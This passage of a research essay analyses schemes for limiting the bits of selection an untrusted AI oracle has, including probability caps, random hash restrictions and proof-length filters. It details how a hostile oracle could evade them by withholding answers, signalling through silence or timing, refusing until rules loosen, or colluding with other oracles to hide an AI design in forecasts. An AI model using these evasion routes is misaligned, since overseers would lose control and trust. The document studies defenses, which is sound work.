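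μ(L) = 2^−(2k+1) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2^−2k.

The bare prefix has probability 2^−(2k+1), which is half of this. With c = 2 the oracle can therefore give it for certain.

The operators learn 40 bits about the factor, although the oracle has only one bit of selection. Arithmetic determines the 40 bits, so the operators can't infer anything from them about what the oracle wants. The oracle could try to use its one bit to add a message after the factor, but at c = 2 any five particular bits follow the factor with a probability of at most 1/512. To guarantee those bits, it would need c = 1,024.

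With this measure, truncation gains the operators very little, because at c = 1 they would receive the factor followed by an average of only one random bit. A flatter measure makes truncation more valuable, but truncation then requires more selection because the bare prefix has a share of 1 − r. At r = 0.99, the answer would end with an average of 99 random bits, and to be certain of removing them would take c = 100, or 6.6 bits of selection.

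The oracle needs a larger c if several prefixes are acceptable. In the table with three proofs, it needed c = 2.25 to give 0110 for certain. If the checker ignored any text after the end of a proof, half of each proof's share would go to longer versions with arbitrary text added. The oracle would then need c = 4.5 to give 0110 with nothing after it.

### Reading only the first k symbols

A simpler way to shorten an answer is to have a trusted program delete everything after the first k symbols. This requires no base measure and no proof about the oracle's distribution. If the symbols are bits, people receive at most k bits of information, whatever the oracle does.

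But the oracle may be able to choose all k of those bits. If the theorem has valid proofs with every possible 40-bit beginning and the program cuts the answer to 40 bits, the oracle has 40 bits of selection. In the prime factor example, it has one bit.

The prefix left after the cut may also be impossible to check. A proof checker can't verify a 1,000-bit proof from its first 100 bits. The program could run the checker on the whole proof before cutting it, as Christiano's filter does. People would then know that the theorem is true and how one of its proofs begins, but they would still have up to 2⁹⁰⁰ possible endings to search. Gurkenglas's version avoids this problem because the prefix alone is a member of L, and so a complete acceptable answer.

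Cutting an answer to a prefix works better when its early symbols matter most. The first ten digits of a physical constant approximate it well, and people can test them by experiment. Ordinary instructions are riskier to cut, since the program might delete a warning or an exception at the end.

### What the oracle has to prove

To give a single answer x for certain, the oracle must show that μ(L) ≤ c · μ(x), which means bounding the total probability of all acceptable answers, including those nobody has found. A minimality certificate only has to rule out acceptable answers shorter than x.

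In the example with 4,097 proofs, c = 2 is enough to give the short proof, but only if the oracle can show that the theorem has no other proofs of any length. That is unlikely for a real theorem, since people can nearly always pad a proof. At c = 3, the checker would only have to test every string of up to 20 bits, about 2.1 million in total. All longer strings have a combined probability of 2⁻²¹, which fits within the extra allowance even if every one of them is a valid proof. Certifying only that the short proof is the shortest would take about a thousand tests.

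The gap is far wider for longer proofs. For a 1,000-bit proof, searching for shorter ones covers about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, while certifying a small c in this way means testing more than 2²⁰⁰⁰. A steeper measure reduces the work. At r = 1/4, the search only has to reach strings of about 1,500 bits instead of 2,000, and as r approaches zero, the requirement approaches an ordinary minimality certificate.

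Gurkenglas noted that each doubling of c makes the oracle's job easier, and for exhaustive search it roughly halves the number of strings to test. It takes many doublings before this helps. With r = 1/2, a minimality certificate for an n-bit proof shows only that μ(L) is at most 2⁻ⁿ, which justifies c = 2ⁿ⁺¹. For a 1,000-bit proof, that is 1,001 bits of selection. Without a certificate, the oracle can still rely on μ(L) being at most 1, which gives 2,001 bits, and neither limit offers any real protection.

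An oracle might avoid the search by finding a general argument about L. This is easy in the prime factor example, because every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization and so only one prefix is acceptable. But an oracle has little to choose from there anyway. A cap would be most useful for an ordinary theorem, where each proof has endless variations, and nobody has shown how to prove a small cap in that case.

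### Are random answers a safe starting point?

The limit on harm is only as good as the base measure. Gurkenglas assumed that a random answer from *any* 1/c portion of L is safe, including the worst portion. Suppose that one of the 4,096 long proofs is harmful. The oracle gives it with probability 1/8,192 at c = 1 and up to 1/4,096 at c = 2. At c = 8,192, or 13 bits, the oracle can give it every time, so operators who allow that much in this example are relying on every proof being safe.

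If a random acceptable answer is harmful with probability δ, the oracle's answer is harmful with probability at most cδ. With 5 bits of selection, c is 32, so δ must be below 1 in 3,200 to keep the oracle's probability of harm below 1%. Operators could try to check this by having experts inspect random answers, but they would need about 9,600 harmless answers in a row to be 95% confident. For an unproved theorem, they can't draw any random answers to inspect. For some questions, most of the acceptable answers may also be dangerous, and Gurkenglas gave programs that predict a sequence well as a possible example.

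A measure based on length treats all strings of the same length alike, whether they contain a threat or a list of axioms. A language model could provide a more discriminating measure, because it assigns a probability to every text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use these probabilities to compress text. The best possible compressed length for a text x is −log₂ μ(x), where μ is the distribution x comes from, so texts with a higher probability under the model compress to fewer bits. Compression based on language models reduces familiar kinds of text to about a tenth of their original size, compared with a third for the common program gzip.

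If every string is acceptable, −log₂ μ(x) is also the number of bits of selection that the oracle needs to give x for certain. A text of 1,000 characters takes up 8,000 bits. It would need about 800 bits of selection under a language model that compresses it to a tenth of that size, and 16,001 under the length-based measure. Under the language model's measure, strange names or a bizarre order of lemmas would need many bits of selection, but fluent, persuasive English would need few. The checker would also have to reason about a model with billions of parameters, whereas the length-based measure is a one-line formula.

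### The reception of the proposal

Armstrong asked Gurkenglas, in response to the original entry, to develop the model in more detail. Gurkenglas added the geometric measure and the condition on L, then made a series of edits that added the version with a program, the claim about prefixes and the comparison with quantilizers. Nobody answered the request for feedback, and Gurkenglas complained in the entry about developing the model without any. The proposal won nothing in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, although Armstrong had set aside $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work.

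The contest came up again on 5 March 2026, when a comment under the post *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* linked to it "for inspiration". The post presents research by Rinberg and colleagues on preventing the theft of AI models. If a data centre can send out only a limited amount of data each day, a thief needs longer to copy a model, and compressing the legitimate traffic allows a lower limit. In their most extreme method, a small model attempts a problem, asks a larger one ten yes-or-no questions and revises its answer. A commenter suggested that the same method could protect people from a large model they don't trust, because the small model would do all the writing.

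The comment with the link doesn't mention Gurkenglas's measure, but a commenter who was working on the problem with the research group Redwood proposed something very close to it. Under this proposal, the less likely an answer is according to the trusted small model, the more bits it uses. If that model gives "yes" a 90% probability, a "yes" uses only 0.152 bits of the budget, while a "no" uses 3.3. The large model could then answer freely, and a program would cut off its text after the last word or symbol that fit within the budget.

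With a budget of B bits, every text that gets through has a probability of at least 2⁻ᴮ under the small model. This amounts to Gurkenglas's cap with c = 2ᴮ, the small model as the base measure and L containing every string. No proof is needed because the small model can compute the probabilities itself. But being in L no longer guarantees that an answer is correct, and the cut may leave it unfinished.

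The same commenter also tried having the trusted model propose N actions and letting the untrusted model pick its favourite, but suspected that questions would work better. Ten bits of selection would require 1,024 proposals but only ten questions.

### Does a shorter message make manipulation harder?

Limiting an oracle's bits of selection is useful for safety only if people know how many bits are dangerous. One entrant to *Contest* suggested asking a low-bandwidth oracle for the smallest number of bits with which it could do significant harm if it were malevolent. A malevolent oracle would have a strong reason to give far too high a number, so that people would trust longer messages.

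*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes using chess to study advice from an oracle that may be hostile. A player would receive advice from a program much stronger than either opponent. The program would want the player either to win or to lose, and the player would know only the odds of each. It could suggest one move, several moves, or moves with reasons for them. To measure the program's influence, the experimenters could have the player choose a move first and then decide whether to switch to a suggested one. They would also look for how likely the adviser must be to be friendly before its advice is worth hearing. If players ignored all advice when that chance was below 40%, it would be worse news for oracles in general than if they did so only below 20%.

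Varying the length of the messages would show whether explanations help players recognise good advice or help the hostile program deceive them. Miller and colleagues described the experiment but did not run it. Even the shortest messages would convey a lot of information over a game. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so one suggestion carries about 5 bits, and 40 suggestions carry about 200 bits.

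A simpler game in the same paper shows that a safe length depends on what the message is about. A player opens two doors in turn, and an oracle suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize and another a small one. If the first suggestion leads to the great prize, the player can trust the second, because a hostile oracle would never give the great prize away. Suppose instead that one door also hides a trap that does far more damage than the prize is worth, but only if the player opens it second. A hostile oracle would then give up the prize to earn the player's trust. With eight doors, each message contains only 3 bits in both versions of the game.

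Rinberg and colleagues measured how much a few bits can *help*, using two Anthropic models, Haiku as the small one and Opus as the large one. According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Opus's ten one-bit answers closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier sets of problems, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Allowing 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. On the easier problems, Haiku did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the benefit came from asking them. In 31% of the problems that Haiku then corrected, Opus had answered "yes" to every question.

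Opus was trying to help throughout, so these results don't show what a hostile model could do with the same ten bits. The commenter who suggested using the method for protection claimed that a hostile model would find it extremely hard to get the small model to insert a backdoor (a hidden security flaw) into a program. Suppose the small model receives coin flips instead of answers. Each possible series of ten answers then has a probability of 1/1,024, so a hostile model that chooses the answers can make any outcome at most 1,024 times as likely as the coin flips do. If coin flips lead to a backdoor once in a million runs, a hostile model can achieve one in at most about 0.1% of runs, but if they lead to one in every thousand runs, the limit is above 100% and therefore no help. To test the commenter's claim, researchers could first measure how often coin flips lead to a backdoor, then replace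 Opus with a model instructed to mislead and see how quickly its success rate grows as they allow more questions.

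## Can random restrictions replace the search for the shortest answer?

With a random restriction, the operators randomly draw a rule that most acceptable answers will break, and they release an answer only if it obeys the rule. A simple program can check whether an answer does, so the operators don't need a proof about every acceptable answer, which a minimality certificate and a cap on probabilities both require.

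### Halving the number of proofs

The idea came up in the comments on Christiano's 2010 post about genies. Christiano claimed there that the number of queries needed for an n-bit proof is proportional to log n, not 2n. jimrandomh objected that so few yes-or-no replies could not pick out the first proof in dictionary order. Ten replies, for example, allow only 1,024 combinations. Christiano agreed, but said the owner could get a uniformly random proof instead.

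His method uses random constraints that half of all candidate proofs satisfy. One way to make such a constraint is to toss a coin for each position in the string to decide whether to choose it, then toss one more coin to decide whether the number of 1s in the chosen positions must be even or odd. If positions 2, 3 and 4 are chosen and the number must be even, then 0110 from the earlier example passes and 1001 fails. Any given string passes with probability 1/2, and any two different strings both pass with probability 1/4.

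Each proof has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of satisfying all k constraints, so on average N/2ᵏ of the N proofs remain. The search has three stages.

1. The owner finds the length of the shortest proof, as before.
2. The owner writes a numbered list of random constraints and asks genies for a proof of that length that satisfies the first k of them. By repeatedly halving the range, the owner finds the largest k for which a genie succeeds.
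3. One last genie submits a proof that satisfies those k constraints, and the filter passes on the whole text.

For a 1,000-bit proof, the owner needs 20 queries to find the length, ten to find k and one to get the text. At ten minutes per query, that takes about five hours, while reading out the proof bit by bit would take a week.

The last genie's influence depends on how many proofs it can choose from. Christiano expected one or two. The table shows what happens to 1,024 proofs if the owner fixes k in advance and each proof survives independently of the others.

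| Constraints k | Average number left | None left | Exactly one left | Two or more left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 11 | 0.5 | 60.6% | 30.3% | 9.0% |
| 12 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 19.5% | 2.6% |

If there are 1,024 proofs, ten random constraints leave one on average, but they would leave exactly one only 37% of the time if each proof survived independently. Constraints chosen by coin tosses can do a little worse, because they make the survival of any two strings independent but not that of larger groups. For example, if the 1,024 proofs come from ten free choices that each set one bit, ten constraints leave none 39% of the time, one 29% of the time and several 32% of the time.

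Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that random constraints like these have a reasonable chance of isolating a single solution, whatever the solutions look like. A given proof survives with probability 2⁻ᵏ. It survives alongside some other proof with probability at most (N − 1) · 4⁻ᵏ, so the chance that it survives alone is at least the difference. Adding this up over all N proofs gives

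P(exactly one survives) ≥ N/2ᵏ − N(N − 1)/4ᵏ.

If N proofs are valid, the chance that exactly one survives k random restrictions is at least 3/16 whenever 2ᵏ is between 2N and 4N. For 1,024 proofs, the guaranteed chance is 25% at k = 11 and about 19% at k = 12, but only about 0.1% at k = 10.

Christiano's search does better than a fixed k because it stops at the last constraint that leaves any proof. If the proofs survive independently, it ends with one proof about 72% of the time, two 18% of the time and more than two 10% of the time. With ten free choices, the figures are 50%, 25% and 25%. The owner can check for ties by asking another genie for two different proofs that satisfy the same constraints, and can draw a new list if the genie finds them.

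A dishonest genie can do far more damage here than in the original scheme. Suppose a 1,000-bit proof has 200 free one-bit choices, so that honest genies would end the search at a k of about 200. The third query asks about k = 125. If that genie falsely answers "no" by withholding its proof, the search ends at k = 124, and the last genie can choose among roughly 2⁷⁶ proofs, which gives it 76 bits of selection. In the original scheme, where the owner reads out the proof bit by bit, one false "no" typically changes only one bit.

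### Fischer's proposal

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) puts a similar restriction on a single untrustworthy oracle. Several answers may satisfy it, as long as none is dangerous.

Let S be the set of answers that score better than a threshold the operators have chosen. Let D be the dangerous answers in S, which a hostile oracle would pick to serve its own goal. The operators want a random set R that contains some of S and none of D.

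1. The operators write a program that tests whether an answer is in S.
2. They draw a random hash function h, which assigns each possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1. R is the set of answers with h(x) = 0, about one in m.
3. The oracle has to find an answer that is in both S and R.
4. A program checks both conditions and discards anything that fails.

Fischer took the idea from blockchains, where computers compete to find an input whose hash meets a rare condition. The hash function only has to be *strongly universal*, meaning that any two different answers receive any given pair of numbers with probability 1/m². The even-or-odd constraints have this property. A list of k constraints amounts to a hash function with m = 2ᵏ, so Fischer's condition and Christiano's are mathematically the same. Choosing R by tossing a coin for every 1,000-bit string would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tosses, whereas choosing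 a suitable hash function takes a few thousand tosses.

Fischer proved that with R, the chance that at least one dangerous answer survives is at most |D|/m, because each one survives with probability 1/m. Fischer also proved that about |S|/m good enough answers survive, and that the chance that none do is less than m/|S|.

If 2²⁰ answers are good enough, 2⁵ of those are dangerous, and R keeps one in 2¹², then 256 usable answers remain on average, and between 96 and 416 remain at least 99% of the time. The chance that a dangerous one is among them is at most 32/4,096, or 0.78%. The table shows the effect of other values of m.

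| m | Good enough answers left, on average | Chance that a dangerous one is left, at most | Chance that none are left, less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 4,096 | 12.5% | 0.02% |
| 2¹² | 256 | 0.78% | 0.39% |
| 2¹⁶ | 16 | 0.05% | 6.25% |
| 2¹⁸ | 4 | 0.01% | 25% |

The combined risk is smallest when m is near √(|S| · |D|), which is about 5,800 here. But if no answers are left, the operators only lose an answer, so they have good reason to choose a larger m.

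With 256 answers to choose from, the oracle has 8 bits of selection. The restriction enforces Gurkenglas's cap with c = 256 and a base measure that treats all good enough answers alike. An answer can appear only if it is in R, so its probability is at most 1/m, which is 256 times its share of S. The oracle doesn't have to prove anything about its own distribution. The operators don't need to find any acceptable answers themselves, so the method can be used on an unproved theorem. In the FAQ of *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer notes that when m is close to |S|, the result approximates a quantilizer that picks at random from S.

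### When are dangerous answers rare enough?

All of this protection depends on D being much smaller than m. Fischer expects this because an answer is dangerous only if something has optimized it heavily for a hostile goal, and heavily optimized answers are rare. A plan to take over the world is very hard to devise, so very few texts should contain one.

This shows that dangerous answers are rare among all possible texts, but the proposal needs them to be rare among the good enough ones. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible texts, 2²⁰ of them are good enough, and half of those are dangerous. Only one text in 2⁸¹ is dangerous, yet the method would fail. The argument works if the task is much easier than causing a catastrophe. Fischer accepts this limit and gives a request for 10³⁰ paperclips as an example of an overly ambitious goal. A commenter doubted that D would be small for any *pivotal act*,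 an action large enough to decisively change humanity's prospects with AI, because most such acts involve technology that could easily take over the world.

The operators also have to count every version of each dangerous answer. If each answer in the example can be written in 2²⁰⁰ equivalent ways, there are 2²⁰⁵ dangerous texts. They make up the same fraction of S as before, but with m = 4,096 about 2¹⁹³ of them survive. To restore the original protection, the operators need m = 2²¹². If they count only 2¹⁹⁰ versions of each answer and set m to 2²⁰², about eight dangerous texts survive on average. Accepting only answers in a standard form, with fixed names and a fixed order of lemmas, would remove much of this uncertainty.

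D must also be fixed before anyone draws R. An accomplice who knows the hash function could agree with the oracle on a code in which the first surviving answer in dictionary order means one thing and the second means another. Whether an answer is dangerous would then depend on R, so the bound of |D|/m would no longer apply.

Nobody knows |S| or |D| for an interesting question, so choosing m takes guesswork. Fischer suggested estimating |S| from similar, easier problems with known solutions. A commenter proposed starting with a huge m and lowering it until the oracle produces a proof, which would leave the oracle only a couple of bits of selection. Fischer considered this dangerous, since an oracle could withhold safe answers until m is low enough for a dangerous one to qualify. Redrawing h with the same m has a similar weakness. In the example with 32 dangerous answers, an oracle that waits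 for one of them to qualify has about a 54% chance of succeeding within 100 draws.

Comparing several oracles might expose one that withholds answers. But Fischer worries that all oracles above some level of ability might independently adopt the same strategy. He calls the setup a last resort and would prefer that nobody build such an oracle.

### Can an oracle still find an answer?

An oracle that finds good enough answers one at a time, with no control over their hashes, has to find about m of them before one qualifies. In the original example, the task then takes about 4,000 times as much work.

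With 2²⁰⁰ versions of each answer and m = 2²¹², there are far too many versions to try one by one. But if each free choice sets one bit, the even-or-odd constraints are 212 linear equations in those bits, which a computer can solve almost instantly. About one answer in 4,096 has a version that satisfies them all, so the oracle again needs to find only about 4,096 different answers.

Fischer also considers a weaker oracle, for which the operators might choose a smaller m that leaves a few dangerous answers but makes them too hard to find. This assumes that as m rises, the difficulty of finding safe answers grows no faster than the difficulty of finding dangerous ones. Even-or-odd constraints are a poor choice here, because a hostile oracle can solve the equations to find a dangerous answer that satisfies them. Nobody knows how to solve a cryptographic hash function this way, so using one would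 force any oracle, hostile or honest, to search by trial and error.

### What can one bit do?

In the discussion of *How to safely use an optimizer*, gwern objected that ordinary answers may be unsafe even if the oracle isn't trying to do harm. In gwern's story, the operators ask for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan uses rented servers and several databases. They request it dozens of times, study every version and find nothing suspicious. But none of the versions includes setting a password on the databases, and within hours strangers have copied the backups. The oracle itself is leaked, and people remove its safety training and share it.

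gwern's point was that insecure plans greatly outnumber secure ones, because security takes deliberate work. Fischer replied that this is a different threat. Accidents and human hackers should be easier to guard against than a superintelligent adversary, and careful operators would keep the oracle's computer offline and carry out the plan on another machine. gwern answered that people had already connected language models to the internet, whatever they might have thought wise beforehand. Fischer agreed that his proposal does nothing about that.

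gwern then argued that if insecure options are common, even one bit of selection is dangerous. Suppose the oracle can make a single unnoticed choice between two respectable databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. gwern considered MongoDB's default settings much less secure, so an oracle that always picked it could make a leak nearly certain. The operators would see only sensible arguments for MongoDB.

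Another commenter replied that the choice of database is an important bit, but that Fischer's oracle can't choose which bit to set. If two answers survive the restriction, the oracle can pick one of them or stay silent, and both may use PostgreSQL. The commenter therefore thought that forcing the choice of database would take far more than one bit. Fischer agreed that measuring optimization in bits is subtler than it looks.

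How much the distinction matters depends on how common unsafe answers are. If a fraction δ of the good enough answers are unsafe and n good enough answers survive at random, the probability that a hostile oracle has at least one unsafe answer to pick is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ.

| Unsafe share of good enough answers | One answer left | Two left | 256 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.03% |
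| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 19% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 75% | Nearly 100% |

If half of all plans use MongoDB, an oracle that chooses between two survivors can pick a MongoDB plan 75% of the time. The reply is right that this choice gives the oracle less control than setting the bit directly. But "far more than one bit" is an exaggeration in this case, since seven survivors, or 2.8 bits, are enough for a 99% chance of a MongoDB plan. Under Gurkenglas's cap with c = 2, one bit is enough to pick MongoDB every time. If the operators redraw after every refusal, an oracle with two survivors can also reject pairs of PostgreSQL plans until a MongoDB plan appears.

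gwern's first objection is the stronger of the two. If half of all plans leak, a perfectly random plan leaks half of the time, and no restriction on the oracle's choice can improve on that. Fischer's method can stop an oracle from seeking out rare disasters, but the operators have to deal with common ones by defining S more strictly, for example by rejecting any plan without secure passwords.

The method looks more useful against deliberate sabotage. One commenter worried about a backdoor that works only through a combination of valid code, a compiler bug and a hardware timing fault. Fischer answered that such backdoors should be extremely rare among valid programs. If one valid program in a trillion has one, an oracle choosing among 256 random survivors has about a 1 in 4 billion chance of finding one. The commenter asked whether the restriction could be a set of random style rules, such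 as using only three registers (a processor's small, fast storage slots). Style rules would be much weaker than a hash function, because a saboteur could often rewrite the same backdoor to follow them.

Formal proofs are the most promising use, since they involve no databases or passwords. One otherwise pessimistic commenter thought that asking for a proof this way was getting close to safe, though not very useful for protecting the world. The commenter also suggested that even one malicious bit might substantially raise the chance of doom, depending on how chaos and quantum randomness work. For a single question, choosing between two random surviving answers can at most double that chance.

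### Comparison with the shortest proof

A random restriction needs no minimality certificate, because the program only has to check the proof and its hash. However, the operators can no longer be certain that the released answer is the only one. They know only roughly how many answers should be left, and only if their estimate of |S| is right.

The restriction is also just as likely to keep any given long answer as any given short one. In the earlier example with one proof of 10 bits and 4,096 proofs of 16 bits, a random draw would select the short proof about once in 4,000 tries. Most acceptable texts are close to the operators' length limit, so a draw from all of them would usually produce a padded proof. Christiano avoids this by finding the shortest length first, and Fischer's operators could include a tight length limit in the definition of S.

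An oracle that can influence the encoding or the library of known lemmas can change which proof is shortest. With a random restriction, the oracle can't arrange in advance for a particular proof to survive, provided the operators choose the hash function at random only after fixing the encoding and the library.

However, the search can become much harder. Knowing that a problem has only one solution doesn't make that solution easier to find. Valiant and Vazirani showed that a fast method for formulas with at most one solution would lead to a fast randomized method for every problem in NP. The fifty independent lemmas discussed earlier can appear in about 2²¹⁴ orders, and isolating one order would take about 214 constraints. Finding that order doesn't reduce to solving a simple set of linear equations, as it would if the oracle could set the bits freely. Trying the orders one by one would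 be hopeless, but a program could sort the lemmas into a standard order almost immediately.

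## What can the oracle still convey when only one answer is allowed?

Suppose a filter releases only the first valid proof in shortest-first order. The oracle can't choose between proofs, but it can still choose whether to submit that proof or stay silent. People see one of two results, so the oracle can convey up to one bit per question.

### Silence and timing

A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* pointed out that Fischer's random restrictions leave the same gap, because an oracle could systematically answer some questions and ignore others. The commenter wondered whether it could conquer the world "in one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less", and thought it might.

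An oracle that can only give the unique answer or stay silent can convey at most 1,000 bits over 1,000 questions, enough for a message of about 212 letters. A kilobyte would take about 8,000 questions. An oracle with 200 free binary choices in every proof could convey 200,000 bits over the same 1,000 questions, so requiring a unique answer removes 99.5% of that capacity. An oracle that leaves only ten of the 1,000 questions unanswered can still convey about 78 bits by choosing which ten.

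Honest failures make silence harder to interpret. Suppose the oracle can't answer a fraction p of the questions, a reader can't tell which ones, and the oracle sees each question only when it arrives. An answer is then unmistakable, while a silence may mean nothing. Information theory gives the limit for such a channel as

log₂(1 + (1 − p) · p^(p/(1−p))) bits per question.

The oracle can convey 0.76 bits per question if it fails on a tenth of the questions. If it fails on half, it can convey 0.32 bits per question, or 322 bits over 1,000 questions.

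An oracle can benefit from silence even without a code or an accomplice. If people ask for proofs in ten fields of research and then work on whatever the proofs make possible, the oracle can steer them by answering in only one field. In a discussion of the low-bandwidth design, one participant considered an oracle that foresees both futures and brings about the one it prefers. The participant estimated that this would at most double the chance of an outcome the oracle wants, such as the creation of another AI with the same goals.

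The doubling is relative to tossing a coin to decide whether the oracle answers. Over n questions, the factor is at most 2ⁿ. If random silences would lead to a catastrophe once in a billion runs, an oracle with ten questions could raise that to at most about one in a million. With thirty questions, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The oracle can convey far more by choosing when to answer than by choosing whether to answer. The table is for an oracle that has ten minutes for each question and may submit its proof at any moment.

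| What people can observe | Possible results per question | Bits per question | Bits over 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or silence, reported at a fixed time | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| The second in which an answer arrives | 601 | 9.2 | 9,231 |
| The millisecond in which an answer arrives | 600,001 | 19.2 | 19,195 |

The commenter on Fischer's post assumed that sensible operators would deliver every result at a fixed time. The filter's error messages need the same care, because if the filter reports four different reasons for rejecting a submission, the oracle can choose among five results, including acceptance, and so convey 2.3 bits.

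Fischer agreed with the comment and thought the total could be well over a kilobyte if the oracle tricked people into asking many questions, asking different ones or relaxing the restriction too far. But he thought that exploiting silence would take nearly perfect coordination. The oracles would have to predict, for all kinds of questions, whether people could find the answer some other way, perhaps with another oracle's help. If they guessed wrong, the operators would catch them and could scrap or retrain them.

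### Asking again after a refusal

Operators who get no answer may be tempted to relax the rules and try again. In Gurkenglas's scheme, they would do this by raising c, the factor by which the oracle may increase an answer's probability above its share of the base measure. Gurkenglas warned that repeatedly raising c would be disastrous if the oracle cooperates with itself across episodes, because it could use each refusal to gain more freedom.

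In the earlier example with three proofs, the proof 10110 has a share of 1/9. If the operators start at c = 1 and double it after every refusal, the highest probability with which the oracle can give 10110 rises from 1/9 to 2/9, 4/9 and 8/9. After four refusals, c reaches 16 and the oracle can give 10110 with certainty. An oracle that cared only about the current episode would answer at the first value of c for which it could prove that it obeyed the cap.

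A series of refusals conveys little information by itself. If the operators are willing to double c up to 200 times, the oracle can stop refusing at any of 201 points, and that choice conveys only 7.7 bits. But if the oracle waits until the end, it obtains 200 bits of selection. The rest of those bits come from the operators' doubling of c, so they should judge the scheme by the largest c they would ever grant.

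Giving up after one refusal is safer, but Gurkenglas saw a remaining risk. The oracle might refuse in order to help some other AI, which could take over the world if the operators lacked the answer and failed to build a better system. Gurkenglas considered this hardly worse than never having run the oracle.

Fischer's operators face the same temptation to lower m, which makes the random restriction easier to satisfy. The commenter who suggested starting with a huge m and lowering it assumed that the oracle wasn't withholding answers, and said that people should give up on using one that was. The operators may not be able to tell whether an oracle is withholding answers, because a refusal looks exactly like a failure. Fischer imagined oracles reasoning that all systems as capable as themselves should ignore questions with some property X, so that people would drop the restriction. Comparing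 the oracles' answers would then not show that they were withholding any.

Retries are also a problem for the counterfactual oracle, because people may ask the same question again after an erasure. A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the 2017 paper, suggested having the oracle assume that nobody would read any of its future answers either. Armstrong replied that its answers would then describe a world with n erasures in a row, where the questioner was probably very frustrated. He preferred to make erasures rarer and keep the ban on repeated questions.

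If the chance of an erasure is one in a thousand, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion. A proof is equally valid in a world where that happens, so the distortion Armstrong feared would not affect it. But the oracle's incentive to supply the proof would be a million times weaker than with a single erasure.

### Would an oracle give up its reward to stay silent?

Under the certificate scheme, a counterfactual oracle receives a reward of 1 if an erasure occurs and the filter accepts its proof. If the chance of an erasure is one in a thousand, staying silent lowers its expected reward by 0.001. An oracle that maximizes only its reward in the current episode would therefore answer whenever it could. An oracle would use silence as a signal only if it gave more weight to something else, such as a reward in a later episode.

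Armstrong and his critics disagreed about whether designers can rule this out. One reader of *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with the same manipulative text, K. Sooner or later K is not erased, so people read it and release the oracle, which then collects the maximum reward. Armstrong answered that the episode ends before anyone reads K, so the oracle has no incentive to influence what follows. The reader asked whether he was assuming that the AI would "play nice". Armstrong replied that designers give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can define it for one episode only, and can also train the oracle in separate episodes if needed.

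Another reader of *Oracle paper* accepted separate episodes and still found a problem.

1. Let K now be a set of outputs that make people more likely to release all future oracles.
2. Let K* be the event that some other oracle gave an output from K before this one started.
3. The oracle expects other oracles in its position to reason as it does. If it chooses an output from K, it therefore becomes more confident that K* has happened.
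4. If K* has happened, an oracle that is already free might release this one in the moments before its shutdown, while the episode is still running.

The oracle's choice changes its best guess about the past, but not the past itself. An oracle that chooses whichever action goes with the best expected result would still count the changed guess as a reason to output K. If an honest answer is worth 0.001 and release is worth 1, K is the better choice if it raises the oracle's estimate of its chance of release by more than about one in a thousand.

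An oracle that follows *causal decision theory* considers only what its action would cause, so it would ignore this evidence. The difference also matters for *acausal trade*. As *Acausal trade* explains, two agents trade this way when each predicts what the other wants and does it, and both benefit, even if they can't communicate. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent that looks only at the consequences of its own decision always finds that betraying the other is better for it.

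Critics in another thread doubted that shutting an oracle down after each answer would make its outlook that narrow. They argued that an intelligent oracle would realise that a nearly identical successor would soon face a similar question, and would still have a reason to escape if it wanted that successor to do well. Some participants replied that designers could choose a goal that covers only the current step, though one of them noted that this seemed to require causal decision theory as well. A more sceptical participant asked how anyone could be sure of shutting the oracle down in time, since it needs at least a little time to think.

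Armstrong assumes that the oracle ends up with the goal its designers specified and reasons causally about it. The first assumption is reasonable if the goal is written directly into the oracle's code. The critics are more convincing about an oracle that learns its goal through training. As Rubi and Johannes point out, several different policies can achieve the lowest possible loss on the same training data, so good results in training don't rule out an oracle that also cares about its successors.

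The zero reward for published answers could also interfere with learning. If erasures happen once in a thousand episodes, a good answer gets no reward in the other 999, and a system trained on all thousand may learn to treat good answers as worthless. One participant suggested skipping the learning step whenever people read the answer, and the critic who raised the problem agreed that this would solve it.

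Armstrong later acknowledged that cooperation of this kind would break both oracle designs in the 2017 paper. Just two counterfactual oracles could cooperate by each hiding the design of a new AI in the least significant digits of its forecast, which reduces accuracy only slightly. If one forecast is erased and people read the other, they build the AI, which then takes control of whatever the erased forecast was about and makes that forecast come true.

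Causal decision theory doesn't fully protect against this. Suppose an oracle deduces that another oracle is certain to publish such a message. The first oracle is rewarded only if its own forecast is erased, and in 99.9% of those cases people read the other forecast. Its best forecast is then the manipulative one, because the resulting AI will make it true.

Unique proofs are much less vulnerable to this plan. They have no spare digits in which to hide a design, and no AI can make an invalid proof valid. The checker can also give the reward within seconds, whereas a share price forecast may take three months to score. A shorter episode leaves less time for another AI to interfere, although an AI that could tamper with the checker or the record of the reward would still be a threat. The filter would block the text K, so an oracle could cooperate with others only through silence, which is unlikely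 to persuade people to release anything.

### Unique outputs in cryptography

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem since Gustavus Simmons's work on *subliminal channels* in 1983 and 1984. A subliminal channel hides a message in the output of a cryptographic program, such as a digital signature, while the output still looks normal to everyone else.

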